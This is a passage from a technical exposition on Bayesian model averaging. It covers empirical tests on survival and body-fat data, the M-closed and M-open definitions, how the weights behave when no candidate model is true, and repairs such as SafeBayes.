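The theorem takes its expectation under the model average, but an analyst can also score forecasts against actual outcomes. Hoeting and colleagues did this, and Sroka and colleagues summarise the results. The first dataset came from a Mayo Clinic trial, run from 1974 to 1984, of a drug called DPCA for primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease. After the analysts dropped eight patients with missing records, 304 remained, of whom 123 had died. The candidate models were Cox regressions, which relate a patient's risk of death to a weighted sum of variables. Each used a different subset of variables, drawn from 15 that included the treatment.

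On the full data, the most probable model, which a stepwise search also selected, had a posterior probability of only 17%. The model that Fleming and Harrington published in 1991 had a probability of 5%. The analysts also added up the probabilities of all the models that included a given variable. The total for urinary copper was 72%, although its p-value in the stepwise model was 0.009, which most researchers would read as strong evidence. The total for DPCA was 2%, which is evidence that the drug had no effect, not just a failure to find one.

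To test the forecasts, the analysts split the patients at random into two groups, fitted the models to one and predicted deaths in the other. A Cox model does not specify the overall death rate, so they used a modified log score. For each death, the score uses the probability each method gave that this patient, out of everyone still at risk, would be the one to die at that time. For each method, the high-risk group in the table is the patients with the highest predicted risk.

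| Method | Score on held-out patients (higher is better) | Deaths in the high-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| BMA | −217.1 | 43 of 53 (81%) |
| Stepwise selection | −220.7 | 43 of 57 (75%) |
| Most probable single model | −221.6 | 46 of 64 (72%) |

BMA beats stepwise selection by 3.6, or 0.059 for each of the 61 deaths in the test group. Since e to the power 0.059 is 1.06, the analysts described BMA as 6% better at predicting who was at risk. Raftery, Madigan and Volinsky (1996) had analyzed the same trial in *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Survival Analysis Improves Predictive Performance* and called the improvement large enough that it "could be clinically useful".

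In his comment on the 1999 article, Draper gives the death rates in the high-risk groups standard errors of 5 or 6 percentage points, about as large as the differences between the methods, and calls the result "hardly a rousing victory for BMA". The counts support his view, since BMA and stepwise selection placed the same number of patients who died in the high-risk group, and the difference between the death rates of 81% and 75% comes from four survivors. Draper expected that repeating the random split many times would show an advantage that was statistically significant but not large in practice. Volinsky, Madigan and colleagues (1997), in *Bayesian Model Averaging in Proportional Hazard Models*, also found that BMA predicted better than standard selection, in a study of stroke risk.

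The second experiment tested whether BMA's intervals are as reliable as they should be. The dataset contained an accurate body fat measurement for each of 251 men, along with 13 variables that are easier to collect: age, weight, height and ten body measurements such as abdomen circumference. Each variable can be included or left out, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 possible regressions. Three standard selection methods all chose the same eight-variable model. BMA gave 14% of the probability to its most probable model and 57% to the top ten together.

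The analysts then fitted the models to 142 of the men and computed 90% prediction intervals for the other 109. According to Wang, BMA's intervals contained the true value for 90.8% of these men, while the selected models' intervals contained it for less than 85%. The selected models were overconfident, as Hoeting and colleagues had predicted.

Draper asked why anyone should select variables at all. A single regression with all 13 variables gave intervals that covered 86.4% of the held-out men, with a standard error of 3.3 points. That is better than the selected models and worse than BMA's 90.8%, but with so few men the gap from BMA could easily be chance. Draper also simulated a dataset ten times as large with the same means and correlations. The full regression's intervals then covered 89.2% of the held-out cases, which removed most of the shortfall. On this evidence, averaging clearly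 improves on selecting variables when there are a few hundred cases, but it has a much smaller advantage over keeping all the variables.

Probably neither list contained the true model. Nobody thinks, for example, that body fat is exactly a weighted sum of tape measurements plus random error. The optimality theorem therefore cannot explain why BMA did well, although the experiments show that BMA can help when its assumption is false. More likely, BMA did well because the samples were small and the models similar, so no model had more than 17% of the probability on the full data and BMA averaged over many of them. Neither experiment tested BMA on a dataset large enough for one wrong model to get nearly all the weight.

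## The assumption that the true model is on the list, and why it can fail

José Bernardo and Adrian Smith's 1994 textbook *Bayesian Theory* introduced the terms M-closed, M-completed (most later authors write M-complete) and M-open, which statisticians use to describe how a list of candidates, such as the body-fat regressions, relates to the truth. The M stands for the list of models.

Gutiérrez-Peña (2022), in *Model selection as point estimation*, restates the definitions of the three views. In the M-closed view, the analyst believes that one of the listed models is true. In the other two, the listed models are only the ones available. In the M-completed view, the analyst judges them against a separate belief model, a full account of what he or she thinks is going on. In the M-open view, the analyst has no belief model, perhaps for lack of time or competence.

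The terms M-completed and M-open describe an analyst's position, so two analysts studying the same patients can face different kinds of problem. A hospital statistician who has built an elaborate simulation of a disease and trusts it, but must give doctors one of three short formulas, has an M-completed problem. A colleague choosing among the same three formulas without a simulation has an M-open problem.

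### What M-open means

Later authors often rewrote the definitions as claims about the data-generating process, and they disagree about M-open. For Yao and colleagues, a true model exists in an M-open problem and the analyst knows it is off the list, but specifying it would take too much time, expertise or computation. Clarke, Clarke and Yu (2013), in *Prediction in M-complete Problems with Limited Sample Size*, reserve the term for processes so complex that no true model can be imagined. Their example is the collected works of Shakespeare, read as a sequence of letters. Shakespeare produced the sequence, and a forecaster could use the first thousand letters to predict the next one better than by guessing, but Clarke and colleagues see no sense in modelling the mechanism that generated it. They say the same of the sequence of nucleotides in a chromosome and of one consumer's purchases over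 time.

Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, read Bernardo and Smith much as Yao and colleagues do. However, they adopt the stronger definition so that the M-complete and M-open classes cannot overlap. Nold, Meinfelder and Kaplan (2024), in *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking*, use M-open for any averaging that does not assume that a true model is on the list. Steel drops the M-complete category.

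| Source | M-complete | M-open |
|---|---|---|
| Bernardo and Smith, as Gutiérrez-Peña restates them | The analyst has a belief model separate from the list | The analyst has no such model |
| Yao and colleagues | A true model exists off the list; the analyst uses the list because it is easier to compute or explain | A true model exists off the list, but the analyst cannot specify it |
| Clarke and colleagues | The analyst can imagine a true model but cannot write it down explicitly | Nobody can even imagine a true model |
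| Nold and colleagues | A true model exists but is intractable | The analyst averages without assuming that the true model is on the list |
| Steel | Not used | The true model is not on the list |

A process too complicated to write down is therefore M-open for Yao and colleagues and M-complete for Clarke and colleagues. Zulj, Jin and Magnusson (2024), in *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators*, remark that authors do not entirely agree on the definitions, and the disagreement affects what anyone can prove. KL divergence measures the distance from a true distribution, so if there is no true distribution, neither the divergence nor the claim that one candidate is closest to the truth has any meaning. To show how a method behaves as the sample grows, Zulj and colleagues had to assume an M-complete problem, because their argument depends on there being a data-generating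 process. Le and Clarke restricted their theorem in the same way.

Under the strong definition of M-open, an analyst can only compare how well different forecasters predict. Clarke and colleagues think such problems are less common than M-complete ones, since most researchers believe that a true model of their subject exists even if they can only approximate it. They also suggest that an example Clyde published as M-open in 2012 was really a very complex M-complete problem. I doubt anyone could settle such a case by looking at the data.

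For BMA, the important distinction is whether the problem is M-closed, meaning that the true model is on the list. Software calculates the weights the same way whether it is or not. Nold and colleagues note that BMA programs usually start by giving every model the same prior probability, which assumes that one of them is true. An analyst can therefore make the M-closed assumption just by keeping the default prior.

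### The truth, the belief and the prior

"M-closed" has been defined both as a fact about the candidate models and as a belief about them. Yao and colleagues use the term when the true model is one of the candidates, though nobody knows which. Zulj and colleagues use it when people believe that one of the candidates is true. People can wrongly believe that their list contains the true model, or have a list that contains it without being confident that it does.

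One argument for BMA requires only that the analyst believe the true model is on the list. An analyst who believes this can apply Bayes' theorem to the list and will expect the average to forecast best. That expectation follows from the analyst's own probabilities, whatever process produced the data. Another argument is the theorem that the true model's probability tends to 1, which requires the true model to actually be on the list.

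As the two coin factories showed, the average is optimal only if the prior inside each model is also right. This condition is separate from whether the true model is on the list and whether the analyst believes it is.

Having the true model on the list ensures a good result eventually, but a poor prior can delay it for a long time. Suppose that a measurement has a true average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1. One model fixes the average at 0. The other, which is correct, leaves the average unknown and gives it a normal prior centred on 0. The analyst starts from even odds and takes 100 measurements, which average exactly 0.3. If the prior's standard deviation is 1, the Bayes factor for the correct model is 8.6, and its probability is 0.90. If the prior's standard deviation is 1,000, the Bayes factor is 0.009, and the correct model's probability is less than 1%. With 400 measurements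 and the same average, its probability is above 0.999 under either prior.

### Testing the definitions on cases

The clearest M-closed problem is a computer simulation that generates its data from one of the candidate models. Vehtari and Ojanen (2012), in *Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment and selection*, give this example and say that, taken literally, the M-closed view suits only an analyst who knows for certain that the true mechanism is on the list. A simulation is not M-closed if the model that generated the data is missing from the list. Clarke and colleagues ran simulations in which a program picked a curve at random, added noise to points on it, and tried to predict the next point with up to 29 terms of a standard mathematical series. The true curve was stored in the computer's memory, but in general it was not among the candidates.

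Some scientific questions also have a short and complete list of answers. For example, two genes lie either on the same chromosome or on different ones. But BMA compares models, and a model must also assign a probability to every possible observation. In the usual textbook account, if a parent carries particular variants of two genes on different chromosomes, half of its offspring inherit them in the parent's original combinations and half in new ones. If the genes share a chromosome, new combinations are rarer, at a rate between 0 and 0.5 that depends on how far apart the genes are.

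Suppose that the genes are on different chromosomes, but offspring with one of the two new combinations survive only 60% as often as the rest. Among 1,000 surviving offspring, about 556 will then have an original combination. Neither candidate model is true, because neither allows for unequal survival, although one correctly places the genes on different chromosomes. With a uniform prior on the rate, the Bayes factor is about 42 in favour of a shared chromosome, so even prior odds lead to a probability of 0.98 for the wrong answer.

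The same difficulty arises in estimating how many mints struck a hoard of Roman coins. The candidates can cover every possible number of mints and still all be wrong about how the coins' weights are distributed. Suppose that the weights from any one mint are lopsided, with a long tail of light coins, but every candidate assumes a symmetrical bell curve for each mint. Two bell curves can fit a lopsided distribution better than one, so a large enough hoard will provide evidence for a second mint that never existed. A popular flexible alternative, the Dirichlet process, allows for infinitely many mints. The Roman Empire had a finite number, but the assumption may be close enough for a small hoard.

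Steel considers M-open, in which the true model is not on the list, the more realistic setting for economics. The regressions that economists use to explain national growth are an example. One widely used dataset covers 72 countries and has 41 candidate variables, which give about two trillion models that differ only in which variables they include. In the standard version, all of them assume that growth is a weighted sum of the included variables plus normally distributed error, with the same weights for every country. If any of these shared assumptions is wrong, the true model is not on the list.

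The study of capital punishment that Steel cites had only 20 models. They differed in the type of probability model, the choice of variables, whether states could differ, and the handling of states with no recorded murders. Yet even on this much shorter list, some models implied that executions save lives and others that they lead to more deaths. The variety of models on a list is a better guide than their number to whether the list might contain something close to the truth.

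Steel also gives a case where widening the list of models changed the conclusion. Two influential studies of economic growth found that the quality of a country's institutions was the only robust driver of development, and a third found that trade mattered most. Each considered a limited set of models built around a particular theory. Later studies that applied BMA to broader sets found that institutions, trade and geography all mattered. A model left off the list adds nothing to the average, so researchers cannot learn from BMA that they were wrong to omit a theory.

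Experts in nuclear physics agree that the true model is not among their candidates. The Nuclear TALENT course notes on Bayesian model averaging state that no nuclear model represents reality exactly and that physicists can only hope some models are usefully close. The notes warn that BMA can mislead when the list has no perfect model, but add that it has been useful in some nuclear problems. Some nuclear models also predict well only in certain physical regimes, which a single weight per model cannot express.

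### How the truth comes to be missing

Analysts often deliberately leave the model they believe off the list because the listed models are easier to compute or explain. Yao and colleagues give this as the reason for working with M-complete problems. Sometimes limits in the data make the simplification necessary. Nold and colleagues, who studied reading scores from the 2018 round of the international PISA tests, point out that a survey may lack the variables a model needs or measure them poorly. In that case, a researcher cannot fit the model even if they know exactly which one to fit.

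A less visible problem arises when every candidate wrongly treats the observations as independent. Steel mentions assumptions about dependence among the many choices that go into specifying a model, but a list that varies only the explanatory variables never varies these. Suppose that the machine that repeats its previous result 70% of the time gives 550 heads in 1,000 tosses. The Bayes factor for M2, the unknown θ, over M1, the fair coin, is 5.9, so from even odds M2 has a probability of 0.85. Yet the machine produces heads exactly half the time in the long run. Its streaks make the total more variable, so it strays that far from 500 heads in about 4% of runs, compared with only about 0.2% for a fair coin with independent tosses. Adding more models with other priors for θ would not help, since all of them would ignore the order of the tosses.

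Limits on computation and expertise keep other models off the list. Zulj and colleagues represent a complicated process as an outcome that depends on infinitely many factors, each with its own weight. They can reason about this process mathematically, but nobody could put it on a list and fit it to a finite dataset. A researcher who could write down a better model may still be unable to compute its marginal likelihood, or may not have enough time to develop it.

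The right explanation may also be one that nobody has thought of, a problem that philosophers of science have studied at length. The precognition data were nearly an example. Bartoš and colleagues could overturn the four-model answer only because psychologists already knew about publication bias.

Sometimes an analyst can tell from the data that something is missing from the list of models, but not what. Nold and colleagues recommend posterior predictive checks, in which the analyst simulates new datasets from a fitted model and compares them with the real one. M1 and M2 fail this check badly on the sequence of fifteen heads followed by five tails. Both models treat all 15,504 arrangements of fifteen heads and five tails as equally probable, and only two of those arrangements keep all the heads together and all the tails together, as the actual sequence did.

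This kind of check can detect only the faults that the analyst thinks to look for. Comparing the total number of heads, for example, would have revealed nothing wrong.

### When a near miss does no harm

Almost no applied problem would qualify as M-closed if the term required a perfect model. Clarke and colleagues relax the requirement and count a problem as M-closed if the error from misspecification is negligible compared with every other source of error. Whether a problem qualifies then depends on the sample size, because the other errors shrink as data accumulate and the misspecification error does not.

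A forecaster who uses M2 for the streaky machine predicts less well than the true model would, partly because M2 ignores the streaks and partly because the forecaster has to estimate θ. Ignoring the streaks lowers the log score by 0.082 per toss, however long the run. Estimating θ lowers it by about 1/(2n) on the next toss after n tosses of a memoryless coin, and by somewhat more for a streaky one. For this machine, the loss from ignoring the streaks is the larger of the two after about ten tosses.

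A machine that repeats its previous result 52% of the time is much closer to the models on the list. Ignoring its streaks lowers the log score by only 0.0008 per toss on average, and the error from estimating θ remains larger until nearly 700 tosses. Adding a better model to the list would not help much before then. After 1,000 tosses, a model that allowed for repetition would have improved the total log score by about 0.8, but the BIC penalty for its extra parameter would be 3.5. After 10,000 tosses, the improvement would be about 8 and the penalty only 4.6, so the analyst would probably discover the streaks. As a rough rule, a misspecification is harmless as long as the sample is too small to reveal it.

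This rule covers only questions that resemble the data. The O-ring models fitted the record of warm launches about equally well but gave different forecasts for 31°F. A model can have a fault that the sample is far too small to reveal at the temperatures already tried, but that ruins its forecast at a new one. When every model is wrong, the one that forecasts best in one region may not be the best in another, whereas a true model would be best in both.

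At the other extreme, Clarke and colleagues argue that some M-complete problems are so hard that the existence of a true model does not help. Any change that reduces the systematic error of the forecasts increases their variability by a similar amount. In some of their simulations, the forecasting methods then defaulted to the simplest model on the list, which they call the "bail-out effect", and in others to the most complex. In neither case did this mean that the chosen model was a good approximation.

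Vehtari and Ojanen accept that strict M-closed problems are rare but think it often reasonable to proceed as if the true model were on the list, since BMA has predicted well in practice. The experiments on liver patients and body fat support this view, but their samples were small (304 patients and 251 men). An economist with 72 countries and 41 variables is in a similar position, because errors in estimating the coefficients will probably be much larger than the error from assuming that the variables' effects add up. Someone who fits the same kind of regression to the records of a million households has almost no estimation error, and most of the remaining error comes from the form of the models.

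## Where the average goes when no candidate is true

BMA's weights still sum to one when there are enough data to reveal faults in every candidate, as with the million household records. If the observations are independent, the weight goes to the candidate with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution, even when the next candidate is almost as close.

### Why the closest model gets all the weight

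Take two candidates, M1 and M2, that have no unknown parameters, and let q1(x) and q2(x) be the probabilities they give to an observation x. The observations x1 to xn are independent draws from the true distribution p. The logarithm of the Bayes factor for M1 over M2 is a sum with one term per observation:

ln BF = ln [q1(x1) / q2(x1)] + … + ln [q1(xn) / q2(xn)].

By the law of large numbers, the average of these terms approaches its expected value under p, which is

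Σ p(x) ln [q1(x) / q2(x)] = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q2(x)] − Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q1(x)] = KL(p‖q2) − KL(p‖q1).

For a large sample, therefore,

ln BF ≈ n × [KL(p‖q2) − KL(p‖q1)].

If M1 is true, its divergence is zero and the formula gives the exponential convergence that makes BMA consistent. If both candidates are false, the log odds still grow in proportion to n, in favour of the model that loses less log score per observation. A lead of 0.01 per observation adds up to 10 after a thousand observations, which means odds of about 22,000 to 1. The prior odds add only a constant to the log odds, so enough data will outweigh them.

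The result changes little when models have unknown parameters. As data accumulate, each model's weight depends on its smallest divergence from p over all its parameter values. The penalty for extra parameters grows only with ln n, so it matters only if two models tie. On the streaky machine, the fair-coin model M1 ties with the unknown-θ model M2, since M2's best setting is θ = 0.5. Nearly all the weight then goes to M1 because M2 is penalized for its extra parameter.

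Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved a theorem about where a posterior ends up when the model is false. Later work extended it, and Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, summarizes that Bayesian inference converges to the parameter value whose distribution is closest in KL divergence to the data-generating process. This applies to BMA because a list of models is equivalent to one large model in which the model label, M1 to MK, is another unknown parameter.

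### Eight wrong models and a better mixture

A mixture of wrong models can be closer to the truth than any one of them, so giving all the weight to the closest candidate can lose accuracy. Yao and colleagues illustrate this with data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1, or N(3.4, 1). The analyst does not know this distribution and has eight candidates with equal prior probabilities: N(1, 1), N(2, 1) and so on up to N(8, 1).

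The KL divergence between two normal distributions with variance 1 is half the squared difference between their means. It is 0.4²/2 = 0.08 for N(3, 1), 0.6²/2 = 0.18 for N(4, 1), and 0.98 for the next closest candidate, N(2, 1). The log odds of N(3, 1) against N(4, 1) therefore grow by 0.1 per observation on average. Their exact value after n observations is n × (3.5 − x̄), where x̄ is the average of the observations.

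BMA therefore ends up forecasting with N(3, 1) alone. Its mean is too low by 0.4, and observations above 4.64 occur about 11% of the time, compared with 5% under N(3, 1). N(4, 1) errs in the opposite direction, so mixing the two with weights of about 0.62 on N(3, 1) and 0.38 on N(4, 1) gives a mean of 3.38 and reduces the loss from 0.08 to 0.011 per observation. The mixture is slightly too spread out, and no choice of weights reproduces N(3.4, 1) exactly.

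The table shows what BMA does in samples that happen to average exactly 3.4.

| Observations | BMA weight on N(3, 1) | BMA weight on N(4, 1) | Log score lost per new observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.039 |
| 50 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.077 |
| 100 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.080 |
| Best mixture | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.011 |

The match at five observations is a coincidence. BMA's weights depend on how well the data distinguish the candidates, and at this sample size they are close to the proportions that forecast best. After that, every additional observation makes the forecast worse. In simulations by Yao and colleagues, a mixture with weights chosen for predictive performance scored higher than BMA at all but the smallest sample sizes.

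The sample average varies around 3.4, so the log odds vary from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of √n. After 100 observations the expected log odds are 10 and the standard deviation is also 10. In about 16% of such samples the average exceeds 3.5 and the log odds favor N(4, 1), often by a wide margin. After 1,000 observations this happens in fewer than one sample in a thousand. In general, if the log odds favor the closest model by an average of δ per observation, and each observation's contribution has a standard deviation of s, the sample must be much larger than (s/δ)², which is 100 here, before the log odds reliably favor the closest model.

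BMA's forecast also depends on how many near-copies of a model are on the list. Yao and colleagues fixed the sample size at 15 and added more and more copies of N(4, 1), each with the same prior probability as every other candidate. A copy adds no information, but two copies get twice the prior weight of one. For a sample averaging 3.4, the total posterior weight on N(4, 1) is 0.18 with one copy, 0.31 with two and 0.69 with ten. The second copy helps in that sample, because 0.31 is nearer to the ideal 0.38. But averaged over 500 simulated datasets, BMA's score fell as the copies accumulated, whereas duplicates do not change the best mixture. Statisticians have proposed priors that give less probability to models that resemble one another, which would reduce the problem. More data also reduces it, since ten copies add only ln 10 = 2.3 to the log odds, and 23 more observations offset that on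 average.

Lists of candidate models in applied work rarely contain exact copies, but they often contain many similar models. Two regressions that differ by one unimportant variable give almost the same forecasts, and a list of all possible subsets of variables has many such pairs. If the better models on the list are similar to few others, equal prior probabilities put them at a disadvantage.

The candidates in the eight-model example differ only in their means, but Clarke (2003), in *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking*, found a similar loss in regression. Clarke used eleven explanatory variables and three candidates, which contained variables 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. He generated 100 observations from various true models and measured the squared error of the averaged coefficients. When the first candidate was true, BMA's error was 0.03. He then tried three true models outside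 the list, each differing from the first candidate by three variables.

| Variables in the true model | BMA | Most probable model alone | Weights chosen by predictive performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 7 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 1, 2, 4, 10 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| 1, 2, 10, 11 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

BMA's error is nearly the same in all three rows, and Clarke concluded that it depends mainly on how far the truth is from the nearest candidate. In the first two rows, the second candidate includes variable 4, and in the first row the third candidate includes variable 7. Weights chosen to predict well could use this information, but BMA gained little from it. In the last row, no candidate includes variable 10 or 11, so no weighting could bring them in, and BMA did slightly better.

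Yao and colleagues report a similar pattern for 15 candidate regressions, each using one of 15 relevant variables. BMA forecast better than any method that selected a single model, but its advantage vanished as the sample grew because BMA was itself coming to select a single model.

### Three overlapping circles

Machine-learning researchers had seen this behaviour in experiments but had not agreed on its cause. In *Bayesian Averaging of Classifiers and the Overfitting Problem*, Domingos (2000) used BMA to combine sets of classification rules and compared it with two less principled methods. Bagging trains on many random resamples of the data and combines the resulting models by vote, and partitioning trains on separate portions of the data. BMA had consistently higher error rates than either. Domingos attributed this to a marked tendency to overfit, that is, to match accidental features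 of the training data. This was surprising because many people believed that averaging over models avoided overfitting.

Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, replied that the results were what one should expect. In one example, three circles overlap, and a point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them and to class "x" otherwise. The analyst has one hypothesis for each circle, under which the points inside that circle are "o" and the rest are "x". All three hypotheses are wrong, but an equal-weight majority vote among them always gives the correct class.

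The circles are not placed quite symmetrically, and the top one matches the labels slightly better than the other two. As Minka increased the number of training points, BMA moved its weight away from the equal vote and onto the top circle, and its accuracy on test points fell.

A simple version of the calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each hypothesis assumes that it classifies 80% of points correctly. Whenever one circle is right about a point and another is wrong, the odds shift towards the first by a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4. A circle with ten fewer errors than its rival is therefore favoured by 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, whether the sample has a hundred points or ten thousand. If the two circles disagree about 200 training points, chance could easily produce a lead of ten, since the standard deviation of the lead is about 14.

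Given this arithmetic, Domingos and Minka may both have been right. Small accidental differences in training error become huge differences in weight, which would look like overfitting. But the weights are that extreme only because the formula assumes that one rule set produced all the labels. Minka offered the mismatch between that assumption and the data as a possible explanation of Domingos's results, but did not rerun the experiments.

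Minka describes BMA as "soft model selection". It calculates the probability of a new observation assuming that exactly one of the hypotheses generated all the data so far. Minka notes that even if two hypotheses have error rates of 20% and 19.99%, BMA will eventually put all its weight on the second. If the two disagree on a fifth of all cases, the second's expected lead would take about 20 million examples to match the size of chance variation. Well before that, a chance lead would usually have put most of the weight on one of them.

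Minka's remedy keeps the theorem but changes the hypotheses, so that each is a weighted combination of the three circles. One of these combinations, the equal vote, is exactly right, so the problem becomes M-closed and a Bayesian average over all such combinations converges to the equal vote. The remedy works this neatly only because the example was built so that a combination of the circles is true. In the eight-model example, even the best mixture is slightly wrong.

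### Conditions on the convergence result

The derivation assumed a finite list, independent observations from one unchanging distribution, and a single closest model. If the distribution changes, as it might have for the coin that gave fifteen heads and then five tails, the closest model may change too, and the weights can take many observations to catch up. Without a single closest model, the posterior may never settle. With two equally close candidates, for example, the log odds fluctuate by chance with no steady drift. Berk showed that the posterior can concentrate on a set of more than one parameter value, and gave an example in which it does not converge to any fixed distribution over that set.

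Long or infinite lists of candidates need further conditions. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that the posterior concentrates near the KL-closest distributions that the prior allows. The speed of concentration depends on how varied the candidate distributions are and how much prior probability lies near the closest one.

"Closest" here also means closest under the log score, whose penalty grows without limit as the probability a forecast gave to the outcome approaches zero. Jewson points out that the KL-closest parameter value is therefore sensitive to outliers and to the tails of the model. Suppose that 99% of measurements follow N(0, 1) and the other 1% are recording errors with a value of 10. One candidate is N(0, 1), and the other is a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The second model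 loses an average of 0.318 per genuine measurement relative to the first, but gains 36.8 on each recording error. Averaged over all the data, the second model leads by 0.053 per observation, so with enough data BMA gives it nearly all the weight. An analyst who wanted to describe the genuine measurements would have preferred the first model, which is their true distribution.

### A regression that does not settle

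Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that BMA can stay far from the closest candidate for a long time. Their candidates were 51 regressions, M0 to M50, where Mk used the first k variables. All assumed that the random error has the same variance for every observation. In the simulated data, the outcome was 0.1 times the sum of the first four variables plus random error, so M4 had the right formula. But the program tossed a coin for each observation, and on one side it set all the variables and the outcome to zero. About half the observations therefore lay exactly on the true regression line, and the rest had errors with a variance of 1/20.

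The closest candidate is M4, with the correct coefficients and an error variance of 1/40, the average of the two halves. No other candidate predicts the outcome with a smaller squared error, and M4's estimate of its own typical error is also correct. BMA nevertheless put most of its weight on models with many more variables. Grünwald and van Ommen report in the longer first version of the paper (2014) that, until about 100 observations, BMA's squared error was about three times that of the best candidate. BMA also underestimated the size of its errors. When they removed the easy points and made the error variance constant, so that M4 was true, BMA did very well on every measure.

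The easy points cause the trouble because an average of candidates can be precise at zero and imprecise elsewhere, which no single candidate can. Many overfitted regressions agree closely when all the variables are zero and disagree otherwise. Their average therefore makes a sharp forecast at the easy points, and its high log score there more than makes up for its poor forecasts elsewhere. In one run, after about 90 observations, the average's total log score exceeded the closest candidate's by more than 30. If the models and priors were right, the chance of this would be below e⁻³⁰. Grünwald and van Ommen call the effect hypercompression, because in information theory a higher log score corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data.

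Hypercompression is possible only if some mixture of the candidates is closer to the truth than every single candidate, which is also the case for the eight normal distributions. With those eight, BMA briefly forecasts better than the closest model before its weight concentrates on that model. In the regression, this concentration takes much longer, and until then the average has a good log score but a bad regression line. It works well for an analyst who only wants probability forecasts of new observations, but it gives worse point forecasts and worse estimates of each variable's effect than M4.

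The 2014 version also has a simpler example of how misspecification delays convergence. Two candidate models give a coin a 20% and an 80% chance of landing heads. If the true chance is 60%, the second candidate is closer, but after 50 tosses there is about a 10% chance that it is not ahead. If the second candidate were true, that chance would be less than one in ten thousand. With many candidates, there are more chances for a bad one to lead for a while.

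With 51 candidates, BMA eventually recovered. When Grünwald and van Ommen raised the maximum number of variables from 50 to 100, recovery took much longer, though the extra models made no difference when M4 was true. They suspect, but have not proved, that BMA would never recover with an unlimited number of variables, which would be inconsistency in the strict sense. In 2007, Peter Grünwald and John Langford proved that this happens in a related but more artificial classification problem.

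How often this matters in practice is less certain. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the design to cause trouble, and the effect was smaller when the easy points varied a little around zero. With a prior for the coefficients that Raftery and co-workers had recommended in 1997, BMA did well when half the points were easy but failed dramatically when the proportion was somewhat higher. Rianne de Heide also found the problem in real data, in daily maximum temperatures at Seattle's airport and air pollution readings from London. The size of the errors appears to vary in both datasets, as it does in the simulation.

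The proposed repair is to learn more slowly. The analyst raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

With η = 1 this is Bayes' theorem, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. SafeBayes tries a range of η values between 1 and 1/256. For each η, it goes through the data in order, computes the posterior from the earlier observations and scores predictions of the next one. It scores each parameter value separately and averages the scores, instead of scoring the averaged forecast, so hypercompression doesn't improve the score for that η. The analyst then uses the η with the best total score.

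In a variant of the experiment with polynomial curves as candidates, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 after 100 observations. SafeBayes did far better than BMA when no candidate was true and only slightly worse when M4 was. With easy points it needed about twice as many observations for the same accuracy, which is reasonable because half of them carried almost no information. Standard alternatives, including AIC, BIC and several forms of cross-validation, also had severe problems with these data. Choosing η by maximizing the marginal likelihood failed too, because that criterion rewards hypercompression.

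Jewson reviews SafeBayes among several methods for setting a learning rate, and Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in a supplement to their 2017 paper that it cannot handle some misspecification problems. It also does not help an analyst who wants to combine models, because it is meant to make the posterior settle near the closest candidate, whereas the eight normal distributions forecast best when the weight stays divided. With η fixed at 0.4, the log odds between N(3, 1) and N(4, 1) would grow by 0.04 per observation instead of 0.1. BMA would then need 2.5 times as much data to reach the same weights, but it would still end up with N(3, 1) alone.

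## High confidence in one of several equally wrong models

One of the eight normal distributions was closer to the truth than the rest, so enough data would always lead BMA to it. If two wrong models are equally close to the truth, the data hold no evidence for one over the other. BMA still gives nearly all the weight to one of them in almost every large sample, and which one is a matter of chance. Yang and Zhu (2018) demonstrated this with a coin in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*.

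### A fair coin and two biased models

Suppose that a coin is fair, but the analyst has only two candidates: a 40% chance of heads and a 60% chance. Both models are wrong, and both lose 0.0204 in log score per toss relative to the truth. The analyst starts from even odds. If x of n tosses land heads, the posterior odds for the 0.6 model are

(0.6ˣ × 0.4ⁿ⁻ˣ) / (0.4ˣ × 0.6ⁿ⁻ˣ) = 1.5²ˣ⁻ⁿ.

The exponent, 2x − n, is the number of heads minus the number of tails. Each head adds ln 1.5 = 0.405 to the log odds, and each tail subtracts 0.405. The log odds follow a random walk with no drift, because heads and tails are equally probable, but their typical distance from zero grows with √n. The difference between the number of heads and tails is typically about 32 after 1,000 tosses and 1,000 after a million. A difference of 12 is enough to give one model a probability above 0.99.

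| Tosses | Share of datasets that leave both models between 0.01 and 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.272 |
| 10,000 | 0.088 |
| 100,000 | 0.028 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0088 |

After a million tosses, more than 99% of datasets give one model a posterior probability close to 1, and each model is favored in half of these. A typical lead of 1,000 gives odds of about 10¹⁷⁶ to 1. The lead also keeps returning to zero, so an analyst who kept tossing the same coin would be almost certain of one model and, much later, almost certain of the other.

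Equal weights would have given a forecast of 0.5, the true chance of heads. BMA instead forecasts 0.4 or 0.6 and loses the full 0.0204 per toss. The disagreement term in its variance also vanishes, so the analyst reports the chance of heads as 0.4 or 0.6 with no uncertainty.

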